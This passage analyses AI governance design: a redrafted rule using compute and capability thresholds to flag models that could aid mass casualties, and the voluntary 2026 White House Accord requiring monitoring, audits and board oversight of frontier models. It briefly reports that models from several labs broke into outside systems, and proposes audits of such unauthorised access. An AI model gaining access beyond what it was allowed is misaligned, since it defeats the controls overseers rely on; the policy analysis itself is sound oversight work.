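> The purpose of this rule is to find, before public release, models that could help cause mass casualties. It applies to any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or that scores above the published limit on a test the Agency has chosen for this purpose. By 1 July each year, the Agency must decide whether to change the number of operations or the tests, and must publish its reasons. If it publishes no decision by that date, the number of operations falls to a third of its previous value, but never below 10^25. Developers follow the number in force when they start training.

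| Addition | Mistake it guards against | Cost in clarity | Cost in predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Officials keep applying a number that no longer finds dangerous models | Lawyers can argue about what "could help" means | A court might use the purpose to excuse a model above the number |
| Capability test | An efficient model is dangerous but falls below the number | Developers must follow the Agency's tests as well as count operations | Nobody knows before training how the model will score |
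| Review date | The number goes out of date | Readers must look up the current figure | The number can change every year |
| Default | The Agency does nothing | The number in the text may no longer be the one in force | Small, because anyone can work out the next number |

A rule's stated purpose can guide later changes to it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's reviewers to align their recommended definitions with any federal ones, but only as far as this fits the purposes of the state law. Without stated purposes, the reviewers would have no ground for rejecting a federal threshold that missed most of the models they cared about.

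The capability test has the largest drawback of these additions, because it meets California's criteria for a good definition less well than an operation count does. A developer could estimate a model's score before training it, based on smaller models, but the rule would then depend on a forecast again.

The redraft joins the two tests with "also", so it covers models that meet either one. Suppose that 10 models in 100 are dangerous. The compute threshold catches 6 of them along with 20 harmless ones, the capability test catches 7 along with 9 harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Covering models that meet either test catches about 9 dangerous models and 27 harmless ones, while requiring both catches about 4 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones. The wider rule is better for a filter that leads only to further checks, but catching 27 harmless models would be a serious objection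 to using it for a ban.

The default lowers the number to a third of its previous value because 3 is the bottom of Barnett's range for yearly gains in efficiency. If the Agency missed three reviews in a row, the number would fall to 3.3 × 10^25, then 1.1 × 10^25, and stop at 10^25, the EU's current threshold. Developers would probably press the Agency to act long before that. If the number stayed the same instead, companies just below it would benefit from the Agency's inaction. The weakness of this default is that officials who want a lower number can get one by doing nothing, without ever having to defend it.

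The redraft would probably have covered the most capable Claude models of 2026. It would not have made the break-in at Hugging Face reportable, mainly because of California's definition of an incident.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

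The companies agreed to four layers of control over their frontier models. They will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it, and an independent committee of each company's board will oversee the process. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the wording about break-ins followed incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

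The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the government's AI task force, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

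| Device | In the accord and its timetable |
|---|---|
| Stated premise | A purpose, but no forecast that events could refute |
| Expiry and renewal | None |
| Capability trigger | None; the duties cover frontier models in general |
| Named body to update it | The companies, which will meet regularly to set standards |
| Escape clause | None, though the whole accord is voluntary |
| Outside judge | Auditors for each company's controls, but nobody for the accord's premises |
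| Promises kept apart from requests | Yes, in effect, because each company can do everything it promised alone |

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House described the accord's purpose as ensuring that AI systems behave as expected and that companies find and fix problems promptly. Its main premise is that companies will do this without a legal duty. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Another premise is that six companies can find competent, independent auditors by the end of the year, which Anthropic's own view of outside review gives some reason to doubt.

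The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. That would be the natural response if self-policing failed, but they didn't say what would count as failure or who would declare it. The task force's chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, can press for new dates but can't enforce them. In practice, Trump and Congress will decide whether self-policing has failed, and each company's board will decide whether the company's own controls have failed. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited it with getting companies to accept responsibility, so even its supporters may disagree about whether more should be done.

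The deadlines are easy to check, which is an improvement on the September text, but they mostly concern appointments and paperwork. The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By February, outsiders may know how many auditors have been hired and how many committee meetings have been held, but not whether the controls work.

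One added sentence could give the reference to future laws some force. The companies could agree that if a signatory's model gains unauthorised access to an outside system after 31 January 2027, an independent auditor will report publicly within 90 days on whether the four layers should have prevented it. If the auditor finds that they should have, all six companies would support making the layers a legal requirement. This would give companies a reason to hide break-ins, so the pledge would also need to require them to disclose any that occur.
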